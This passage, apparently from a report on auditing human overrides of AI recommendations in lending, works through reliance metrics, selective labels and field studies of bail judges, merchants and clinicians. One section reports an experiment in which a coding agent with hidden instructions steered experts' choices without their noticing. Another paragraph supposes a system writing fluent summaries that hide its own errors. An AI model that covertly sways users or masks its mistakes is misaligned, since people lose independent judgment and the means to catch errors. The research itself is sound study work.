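Neither the catch rate nor d′ reveals why A accepted 50 wrong recommendations. A may have noticed the error and given way, or may never have noticed it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish these by having people answer before they see the advice. They define two measures for cases in which the person and the AI disagree:

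- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 100% on both.

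Suppose A had recorded an answer before seeing each AI recommendation. On the 80 wrong recommendations, A was right at first in 40 cases and kept that answer in 30, so relative self-reliance is 75%. On the 920 correct ones, A was wrong at first in 150 cases and switched in 120, so relative AI reliance is 80%. A's catch rate is only 37.5%, mainly because A had already made the same mistake as the AI in 40 cases. Teaching A to keep correct first answers could help A catch at most 10 more errors. To catch the other 40, A would need better information or more knowledge of lending.

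Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews, with AI advice that was right half the time. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% and relative AI reliance was 29.6%. The researchers took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people also kept their own answer in 70.4% of the disagreements where the AI was right, so they mostly stuck to their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong. With explanations, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9% and self-reliance barely changed, at 69.5%. This suggests that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong a little, although the rise was only borderline significant.

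Collecting people's first answers takes time, and Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may become anchored to those answers. Most of the evidence also comes from people without relevant expertise, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

#### Comparing the reviewer with an ideal one

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that such measures treat all mistakes alike. Rejecting an answer that was almost certainly right is a worse mistake than choosing wrongly between two that were about equally likely to be right. Their framework scores decisions by expected payoff and compares the reviewer with an ideal reasoner who has the same information.

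The baseline is the accuracy of the AI alone or the person alone, whichever is higher. For A, this is the AI's 92%, since A's first answers were right in 810 of the 1,000 cases (81%). The benchmark is what the ideal reasoner would score by choosing between A's answer and the AI's in each case. If the files contained enough evidence to settle every disagreement, the benchmark would be 96%, because A and the AI were both wrong in only 40 cases. Working together could then have added 4 points, but it added none.

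The framework divides the lost 4 points into two parts. A rejected the AI's answer in 60 disagreements, when only 40 rejections were justified. An ideal reasoner who also had to reject 60 would have scored 94%, so A lost 2 points by overriding too often (reliance loss). A lost the other 2 points by overriding the wrong cases (discrimination loss). Guo and colleagues suggest that telling people how accurate the AI is may help if they misjudge its general reliability, while better incentives or displays may help if they choose badly between individual cases. The benchmark is hard to apply in practice because real files seldom contain enough evidence to settle every disagreement, so the bank would have to estimate how accurate decisions based on that evidence could be.

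### Two standards of success

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, propose that human oversight may count as successful if the person and AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person unaided. A meets only the second criterion, doing 11 points better with the AI than without it but not beating the AI alone.

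In their experiment, the verdicts differed widely. Forty-eight physicians and final-year medical students classified heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI whose accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. When the AI was 90% accurate, participants using it averaged 81%, so human involvement lowered accuracy. In the three later stages, they did better than the AI but worse than the unaided first answers that half of them had recorded.

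The right standard depends on the alternative:

- If the bank could automate the decision, and keeps officers only to improve accuracy, they should beat the AI alone.
- If a person must decide anyway, because of law or policy, the question is whether to give that person the AI's advice. The decisions should then be no worse than unaided ones.
- If a vendor claims that people and AI achieve more together than either does separately, the pair should beat both. Schemmer and colleagues make this their definition of appropriate reliance.

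An organisation may also keep reviewers in case the system malfunctions. Suppose review lowers accuracy by one percentage point in an ordinary month but raises it by 20 points in a month when the system fails. Review then raises average accuracy if the system fails in more than one month in 21. This holds only if reviewers would override a failing system often enough. In the heart-sound experiment, only 12.5% of participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

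### When a refused loan leaves no outcome

The calculations so far assume that someone eventually learns every right answer. But a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call these missing outcomes the selective-labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

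| AI recommends | Officer decides | Does the bank learn whether the applicant would repay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Approve | Decline (override) | No |
| Decline | Approve (override) | Yes |
| Decline | Decline | No |

Suppose 35 of A's 60 overrides were approvals and 25 were refusals. If 21 of the 35 borrowers repaid, the precision of A's approvals is 60%. Nobody knows how many of the 25 refusals were right, so the precision of all 60 overrides could be from 35% to 77%. The bank also can't calculate how many creditworthy applicants A and the AI both turned away.

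Refused applicants might not have behaved like approved ones with similar files, because an officer may have refused them for something that isn't in the file, such as an evasive telephone call. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that some kinds of applicant may also have almost no chance of approval from anyone, which leaves no similar approved cases to learn from.

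#### Random assignment and expert panels

Assigning applications to officers at random makes comparisons between officers fair. If the most experienced officers get the hardest applications, their precision may look poor as a result. Random assignment works only if officers can't swap applications or avoid awkward ones. Some methods for estimating the missing outcomes also depend on random assignment, though it doesn't reveal those outcomes itself.

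An expert panel's judgements substitute for the missing outcome. Several experienced officers judge each refused application independently, without seeing the recommendation or the original decision. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a related idea, training algorithms on both observed outcomes and experts' consistent judgements. In simulations with selective labels, this approach gave the best results except in its known failure mode.

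Relying on a panel means assuming that agreement among experts indicates the right answer. If the experts all distrust short credit histories without good reason, they will confirm one another's mistakes. The bank can partly test the panel by adding old applications with known outcomes to the cases it reviews. If the panel can't distinguish borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted, its verdicts on refused applicants deserve little weight. If it can, the evidence still covers only the kinds of people the bank has lent to.

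#### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Comparing lenient and strict officers can show how often the applicants whom only the strict officers refuse would default. Suppose the bank randomly assigns 10,000 applications to each group. The lenient officers approve 9,000 applicants, of whom 630 default. The strict officers approve 8,000, of whom 400 default. The extra 1,000 approvals brought 230 extra defaults, so about 23% of these borderline applicants default. At the costs above, lending pays only if fewer than 10% default, so the strict officers are right to refuse this group, even though most of them would have repaid.

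*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses a related method, contraction, to compare an algorithm with strict decision-makers. Here, the AI would remove the 1,000 loans it rated riskiest from the 9,000 that the lenient officers approved. If fewer than 400 of the remaining 8,000 defaulted, the AI would have beaten the strict officers at the same approval rate.

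Both calculations need random assignment and large samples. The 23% estimate also assumes that the strict officers approve only the kinds of applicants the lenient officers would approve. If the two groups weigh evidence differently, the extra 230 defaults reflect a difference in skill as well as leniency. Neither calculation covers applicants whom even the lenient officers refuse.

#### Randomly showing the AI's advice

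The bank could also show the AI's recommendation in a random half of cases and hide it in the rest. This would measure how the advice affects accuracy even though outcomes are missing from both halves. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes earlier methods for experiments with judges.

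Suppose each half contains 10,000 applications. Without the recommendation, officers approve 8,000 people, of whom 7,400 repay and 600 default. With it, they approve 8,200, of whom 7,700 repay and 500 default. Let G be the unknown number in each half who would repay if approved. Random assignment makes G about the same in both. The errors are the defaults plus the good applicants whom officers refused:

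- Without the recommendation: 600 + (G − 7,400) = G − 6,800
- With the recommendation: 500 + (G − 7,700) = G − 7,200

The recommendation prevented about 400 errors, whatever G is. With only 1,000 applications in each half, a proportional difference could easily be due to chance.

The calculation tests whether officers do better with the AI than unaided. It can't fully test whether they do better than the AI would alone, because the AI would approve some applicants whom officers refuse in both halves.

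Ben-Michael and colleagues state three assumptions. First, whether the recommendation is shown must not depend on anything about the case that also affects the outcome. Second, every case must have some chance of being shown with the recommendation and some chance of being shown without it. Third, showing the recommendation must affect the outcome only through the decision. A loan officer who sees "high risk" and approves the loan at a higher interest rate breaks the third assumption, because the rate itself may cause a default.

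An officer who sees recommendations in half of the cases may also learn what the AI tends to recommend and apply that to the other half, so decisions in those cases no longer represent unaided judgement. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about designing experiments in which people encounter an algorithm repeatedly. One option is to randomise officers instead of cases, but this requires many more officers.

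### How much 20 overrides can show

Even with complete outcomes, one person's figures are very uncertain. If 10 of A's 20 overrides were right, the 95% confidence interval for A's precision runs from 30% to 70%. If 16 of B's 20 were right, B's interval runs from 58% to 92%. To estimate a precision of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, the bank needs about 80 overrides. At B's override rate, that would take nearly 2,700 cases.

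After the full 1,000 cases each, B leads A in precision by 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Its leads in final accuracy (1.9 standard errors) and d′ (1.6) are not conclusive. The catch rates of 37.5% and 30% are too close to tell apart, because each is based on only 80 errors.

The evidence that B beats the AI is stronger. If B's overrides had been as likely to harm as to help, the net gain would typically differ from zero by about 5.5 decisions, the square root of the number of overrides. The actual gain of 18 is more than three times that.

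Having few errors in the sample also causes a technical problem for d′. A reviewer who catches all five errors in a small sample has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, making the rate 5.5/6, or 92%. This makes d′ finite, but five errors still give very little information.

Ranking officers makes the uncertainty worse by drawing attention to the extremes. Suppose 20 officers all have a true precision of 70% and each makes 20 overrides. By chance alone, the top officer will typically score about 88% and the bottom one about 50%. A manager who rewarded the top officer and retrained the bottom one would be responding to noise. Both would probably score closer to 70% next time, which could make the retraining look effective.

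Differences in caseload also make officers' catch rates hard to compare. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) cite research on performance tests showing that people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they get. An officer whose incorrect AI recommendations mostly contain an obvious typing error will have a higher catch rate than an equally able colleague who gets subtler errors.

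The bank can reduce false alarms by moving each officer's figure towards the team average, and moving it further when the officer has fewer overrides. Suppose the average is 70% and the bank gives it the weight of 20 overrides. An officer who was right on 10 of 20 overrides then gets an estimate of (10 + 14)/40, or 60%. An officer who was right on 100 of 200 gets (100 + 14)/220, or 52%, because the longer record is better evidence of a real problem. The weight should depend on how much officers' results vary beyond what chance would produce. If they vary no more than chance would produce, the bank has no evidence of individual differences and should report only the team's figure.

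## What studies of real overrides have found

People have overridden software in courts, shops and hospitals for decades, so researchers can compare many of those overrides with what happened afterwards. Most of the systems were simple by current standards, such as risk scores built from a few recorded facts, sales forecasts and automatic drug warnings. The value of the overrides varied widely, even among people doing the same job.

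### Bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The law directed the city's judges to release most defendants before trial while minimising misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest). For each defendant, the 62 judges saw two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of those to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

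A judge may override an algorithm to detain more people, or because they assess defendants' risk differently. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of 100 defendants, the researchers compared that decision with releasing the 83 who had the lowest risk scores. They estimated the missing outcomes of detained defendants from differences between strict and lenient judges, who received cases roughly at random.

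About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been. An estimated 69% of judges (95% confidence interval about 41% to 97%) did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. About 10% of judges beat the algorithm.

The main doubt is about the extrapolation to detained defendants. A cruder method, which assumes only that all or none of them would have misbehaved, puts the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%. But when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%. Judges might also care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, but weighting each kind of misconduct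 by its cost to society gave a share of 91%.

Neither years of experience nor how often a judge overrode the algorithm predicted who the better judges were. Former police officers were 25 points less likely to be among them, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, and chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. Past results were a better guide. Judges who were one point behind the algorithm in the earlier half of their cases were, on average, 0.69 points behind it in the later half. The judges averaged about 610 cases and 110 overrides each, far more than the 20 overrides that make a single loan officer's record so uncertain.

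Better and worse judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the score left out. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts risk poorly, and too little to aggravating factors noted in the file, which predict it better. They also overreacted to other cases. After hearing one in which the defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct.

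In a survey, the worse judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

### Randomised trials of a risk score

Two trials tested a different score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and eight or nine facts about criminal history. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge the PSA and its recommendation only when the case number was even. The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests.

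The PSA barely changed the judge's decisions overall. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the judge released people without cash bail in 705 of the 943 cases without the PSA and in 705 of the 948 cases with it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that the judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases without the PSA, and about 5.6 points less often with it. The rate of wrong decisions didn't significantly change. (A decision counted as wrong if it set cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime without it, or released someone who then did.)

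Following the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. The judge did better than the PSA if an unnecessary bail order is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios the results were inconclusive, and no ratio between 0.01 and 100 clearly favoured the PSA.

The two studies tested different things, although this result looks like the opposite of the mid-Atlantic one. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so an algorithm couldn't do worse by being too strict. The Wisconsin analysis tested the recommendations as issued, including their strictness. A score can rank people well but have a badly chosen threshold, and overriding its recommendations is then reasonable until someone fixes the threshold.

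The judges also had different information. In Dane County, lawyers sometimes told the judge about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had less to add.

The Wisconsin results are interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) points out that the case study covers only one judge, which is a more serious problem. If even one in ten judges can beat an algorithm, a trial with one judge is weak evidence about the rest.

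#### Utah

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyse a larger trial of the PSA, with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. In this trial, the judges were much stricter than the PSA. The table shows the judges' decisions when they couldn't see the PSA, with the share of defendants arrested for a new offence within two years in brackets.

| | PSA would recommend release without cash bail | PSA would recommend against it |
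| --- | --- | --- |
| **Judge released without cash bail** | 13.3% of cases (9.8% rearrested) | 5.0% (17.4%) |
| **Judge set cash bail** | 52.7% (14.0%) | 29.0% (23.1%) |

In Utah, judges set cash bail for about 80% of the people whom the PSA would have released without cash bail. When judges saw the PSA, that rate fell to about 72%, and the share of all defendants released without cash bail rose from 18.3% to 23.6%. So the PSA changed decisions, but judges still rejected most of its lenient recommendations.

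Within each column, the people on cash bail had a higher rearrest rate than those released without it. This suggests that the judges could see some risk that the PSA missed. But the comparison is rough, because people can't be rearrested while in jail, and bail itself may change how people behave.

Imai and colleagues argue that a defendant's risk alone can't show whether a strict decision was right. Cash bail makes no difference for defendants who would commit a new crime either way, or who wouldn't commit one either way. For a few, it might make a new crime more likely, perhaps because they lose a job. It prevents a crime only when the defendant would commit one without bail but not with it. A judge may therefore be right that someone is riskier than the PSA suggests and still prevent no crime by setting bail.

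Whether showing judges the PSA improved their decisions depended on how much weight the researchers gave to the burden of bail, and more weight strengthened the case for showing it. The estimates also rely on the assumption that the researchers observed everything that influenced the judges. This is more plausible than usual because Utah's judges decided from written files, which the researchers had.

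### Following a recommendation for cover

Some people may follow a recommendation because it makes a decision easier to defend. A bail judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice, for example, has an excuse if the release goes wrong. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright concludes that recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge, apart from any information they carry.

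Public scrutiny can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra agreement did little for public safety. A bank that responds to a scandal by scrutinising every override could likewise end up with fewer overrides but no better loans.

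*Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool used in US immigration detention that stopped recommending release in June 2017. The paper reports that officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though such recommendations were now much more common. Supervisors offset even that small increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release. Some staff may have read the change as an instruction from above, which would mean they were obeying policy more than trusting software, but the result for the people detained was the same.

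### Hiring, stocking and sales forecasts

Businesses have the advantage of often learning how a decision turned out. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could override the test by hiring a lower-scoring applicant when a higher-scoring one was available. According to a summary by Angelova and colleagues, managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires overall.

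Hoffman and colleagues measured the quality of a hire mainly by how long the person stayed, but a manager might reasonably care about other things, such as how well someone works with customers. They also compared managers with one another, so their results can't show that any particular exception was a mistake. The results are still evidence against the idea that managers who make many exceptions are usually the ones with the best information.

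*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer. Letting merchants override the software's stocking decisions reduced profitability by about 6% on average. Overrides raised profits for products whose sales were still growing but lowered them for mature and declining ones. The software has a long sales record to learn from for older parts, while merchants may know things about newer parts that aren't in the sales data yet. The experiment covered only one retailer, so the 6% may not apply elsewhere, but the same explanation could plausibly apply to other kinds of work.

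#### Small and large adjustments

Sales forecasts allow a finer comparison because people can change them by any amount. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Software produced each initial forecast, and planners could adjust it. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to bring larger improvements, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism about sales.

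The result for large adjustments is impressive because the software's error must be larger for them to improve the forecast. An adjustment improves a forecast only if the software was wrong in that direction by more than half the size of the adjustment. If the software forecasts sales of 1,000 units and a planner raises this to 1,200, the new forecast is closer only if actual sales exceed 1,100. If the planner raises it to 1,020, sales need only exceed 1,010.

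Large adjustments probably did better because planners had a reason for them, such as a promotion missing from the software's data. A planner who changes a forecast from 1,000 to 1,020 may only be reacting to last week's sales, which the software's forecast already reflects. The study can't confirm this, since planners chose which forecasts to adjust and by how much, so a company that ordered its planners to make only large adjustments might just get larger mistakes.

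For a bank, the closest equivalent is an officer who can change a loan's interest rate or size. Cutting $500 from a recommended $20,000 loan is unlikely to reflect much new knowledge, but halving the loan because the applicant's main customer has just gone bankrupt might.

### Drug alerts

Hospital software warns clinicians when a prescription might be dangerous, and they dismiss most of the warnings. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96% across studies. Many of these overrides are justified, although similar rates in an office that reviews loans would suggest a serious problem.

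*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018) found that clinicians overrode about 73% of warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all the kinds of alert in the study, reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. The share was 98% for duplicate drugs, 96.5% for allergies, and 2.2% for warnings that a patient's kidneys might not tolerate a drug. A review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), found that the appropriate share ranged from 29% to 100% between studies.

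A clinician often knows why an apparent duplicate prescription is harmless. For instance, one drug may be about to replace the other, and the software doesn't have access to that plan. When a warning is about dosing for kidney function, the software may have the relevant blood test and the dosing rule, so the clinician has less to add.

A high share of appropriate overrides doesn't show that clinicians read the alerts. If 90 of every 100 alerts are needless, a clinician who dismisses all 100 unread will have an override precision of 90%, but will also miss the ten warnings that mattered. Clinicians reject alerts without reading them in this way because the alert system is usually wrong. Removing needless alerts would give them fewer to read and more reason to read each one, whereas asking them to override less would make them act on more needless alerts.

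Reviewers in these studies generally used patients' records to judge whether overrides were appropriate, so the figures don't show how many patients were harmed. Research on treatment guidelines, which raise a similar problem, has mixed findings. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who found that most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification, and that many physicians did no better than random. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, possibly because of greater expertise.

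Some overrides have more to do with the clinician than with the recommendation. Singh and colleagues, who work for a healthcare company, give the example of a nurse practitioner who rejects a sound recommendation to start a heart drug because he has never started a patient on it. If enough colleagues do the same, a system that learns from overrides could stop recommending the drug. The paper has no outcome data and doesn't estimate how common such cases are, but any organisation that retrains its software on what its staff accept faces this risk.

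### Noticing a wrong score

The best evidence that people can catch a system's errors at work comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which calls to investigate, with help from a score that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what those scores should have been and compared the staff's decisions with both versions.

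Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were faulty, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see when a low score didn't fit a worrying history. Because the errors came from a real fault, the finding is more convincing than one from an experiment with planted errors.

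The study used the repaired score as its standard of correctness, but that score is itself only an estimate of risk. Departing from a miscalculated score is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the right children got help. Staff could also still see many of the family's records despite the fault. If the records themselves had been wrong, staff would have had less to check the score against.

#### The same mistake with a different label

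An experiment suggests that people are less willing to correct some errors when they believe a machine made them (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, *PNAS Nexus*). The researchers gave teachers in Greece identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether its label said an AI or a person had given it. According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers took part, and one piece of work deserved eight points but was given five. Four of its five parts were ticked, so teachers could find the error with simple arithmetic.

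Goulas and colleagues measured how far the teacher's revised mark remained from a fair one. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, this gap was 22% larger when a harsh score was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague. The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient scores.

Unlike the trial of physicians with flawed ChatGPT advice, this experiment gave both groups the same wrong information and changed only its supposed source, so the effect it found for harsh scores came from the source. But general deference to machines would also have affected the lenient scores, where the researchers found no clear effect.

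The teachers were experienced professionals, but they were marking a made-up exercise, and no student depended on the result. They might check more carefully when marking their own pupils' work, or less carefully when they have many papers to mark before a deadline. A bank's equivalent of a harsh grade is wrongly declining an application, which hurts the applicant and may never be discovered.

### Do these findings apply to newer systems?

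The court tools in these studies left a lot of room for human knowledge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that most risk tools now used in criminal justice rely on older statistical methods and a few recorded facts. Across six pretrial tools, the AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is roughly the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court than to one who doesn't, so a coin flip would get 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overriding a tool helps.

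A language model can read a whole loan file, including the letters and notes that older scores left out. An officer who overrides the model because of something in the file therefore has less of an advantage, since the model has probably read it too. Information from outside the file should keep its value. If an applicant explains by phone that a missed payment was the bank's mistake, the officer learns something the model could not have learned from the file.

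A newer model doesn't help much if it gets the same few facts. The Wisconsin researchers gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the inputs that the PSA uses and asked it to decide on bail. Like the PSA, it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. Current models are far more capable, but with the same inputs they would lack the same information.

Errors may also be harder to notice. The hotline staff saw a score that didn't match the family's history. A modern system might misread the history and then write a fluent summary that agrees with its own score, removing the mismatch that revealed the error. Officers with access to the original documents can still catch it, but only if they have a reason to look.

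There is still little field evidence on language models. The Utah analysis is from 2026 but concerns a score that a clerk could calculate by hand, and the teachers in Greece took part in an experiment. The older studies are therefore a better guide to how people misuse their discretion than to how often they will outperform a current system. The mid-Atlantic judges' habit of reacting to the last bad case didn't depend on how the score was built, and a better algorithm would make each of those overrides more harmful.

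## Running a regular review of overrides

Bail judges, merchants and clinicians differed so widely in how well they used their discretion that a bank can't assume its own officers' overrides help. To find out whether they do, the bank can log every decision and regularly have auditors who took no part in those decisions judge a sample. It then sends the results to officers and developers, and in the next round checks whether the changes they made worked.

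### What to record

The log should let an auditor see what the officer saw, because the bank can't reconstruct that later.

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
| --- | --- |
| The application and documents as they stood | Files change, and later information can make a sound decision look careless |
| The recommendation, explanation and stated uncertainty as shown | The screen may have shown a rounded or corrected score |
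| The version of the model and of the screen | An update to either can change what officers do |
| The final decision, including amount and interest rate | A loan can be approved on very different terms |
| The officer's reason | It may contain evidence that the software lacked |
| The time taken and the documents opened | They can expose rubber-stamping |
| The outcome, when it arrives | It may settle who was right |

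Short decision times are more informative than long ones. An officer who accepts a recommendation four seconds after opening a 12-page file can't have read it, but one who takes 20 minutes may have spent that time on something else.

Singh and colleagues also record the clinic's payment contract, because a clinic paid per visit has a reason to refer patients elsewhere instead of starting treatment. The equivalent for a bank is the commission scheme in force that month.

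The log must also distinguish overrides from edits. An officer who corrects an employer's name in the AI's draft letter has made an edit, while one who cuts a recommended $20,000 loan to $12,000 has made an override, even though the applicant still gets a loan. A workable rule is to count a change as an override if it alters what the applicant receives, which software can check by comparing the recommended terms with the final ones. Suppose Reviewer A overrode 60 of 1,000 recommendations and reworded the letters for 200 of the others. Counting those edits as overrides would raise A's override rate from 6% to 26%, although A changed only 60 decisions.

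*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for such records. It stores an override as the difference between the AI's draft and the person's version, with a rationale and tags, in a log where entries can be added but not changed. A reviewer's refusal to decide has its own entry type, because ordinary systems may not distinguish it from a timeout. The protocol is a working draft from the company Brightbeam AI.

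### Recording reasons

An officer can pick the reason for an override from a list of codes or write it in free text. The bank can count codes, but the list leaves out reasons that nobody foresaw when writing it. Free text can capture those, but it takes longer to write and analyse, and busy officers may write "good customer" every time.

Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types, each calling for a different response. The examples below adapt them to a bank.

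| Source of the override | Example | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information the system lacks | A missed payment was the bank's own mistake | Give the system that information |
| A different judgement of the same evidence | The officer considers seasonal income reliable | Check who was right, and correct the model if necessary |
| Lack of time or tools | The officer couldn't verify a payslip before the deadline | Fix the workflow, and don't train the model on the case |
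| A policy that takes precedence | The bank has stopped lending on a type of property | Add the policy to the system |
| Lack of skill or confidence | The officer has never assessed a farm loan | Train or support the officer |

Few officers will tick a box admitting that they don't know how to assess a farm loan. Singh and colleagues accept that people don't label their overrides this way, so they propose inferring the type of override from patterns across many cases.

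A good compromise is a short list of codes plus one sentence that names the evidence. An auditor can check "employer confirmed by phone that the contract is permanent" but not "strong applicant". If "other" becomes the most common code, the list needs revising. The bank should also ask for a reason for a random tenth of acceptances. Otherwise, accepting is always quicker than overriding, and the log has no reasons for decisions where officers agreed with the AI.

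### When reasons don't show what influenced the decision

An officer's stated reason may be sincere and still leave out the AI's influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (estimating causes and effects from data) to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the practitioners worked with Claude Code for about an hour, estimated the benefits of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, and recommended whether to expand or end it.

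*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four decisions in the analysis, each of which had two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and another was whether to weight farms equally or by production. For each participant and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted that view.

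Herdağdelen and colleagues report that participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They switched 60% of the time when they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

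The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, its leans on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Because both options were defensible, the experiment doesn't show that following the agent made anyone's analysis worse. Participants may also have left the agent out of their justifications because people justify a choice by giving arguments for it, wherever those arguments came from. KIberblick notes that participants knew the methods but were new to the subject. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. The agent had instructions to take a side, and an ordinary agent may push less hard, but it isn't neutral. When it wasn't told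 which side to take, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so an organisation that used it widely could end up with the same preferences in most of its analyses.

For an auditor, a well-argued reason is weak evidence that an officer judged the case independently. An officer who declines an applicant for "high debts and a short credit history" may have weighed the file or copied the AI's explanation from the screen. Software can flag reasons that closely match the AI's wording, but an officer who read the file carefully might well cite the same debts. Better evidence comes from recording the officer's view before showing the AI's recommendation, or from hiding the recommendation in a random share of cases.

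### Drawing the sample

Reviewer A accepted 940 recommendations, 50 of which were wrong. An audit of A's 60 overrides would find the 30 that reversed correct recommendations, but none of the 50 wrong recommendations that A accepted. A random sample of 100 acceptances should include about five of those errors.

If the sample contains exactly five errors, the bank would estimate that A let through 47 errors in all, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15 to 105. Since A caught 30 errors, the estimated catch rate is 39%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 67%. The sample is much more useful for a whole team. With 100 acceptances from each of 20 similar officers, the bank would know the share of wrong acceptances to within about one percentage point.

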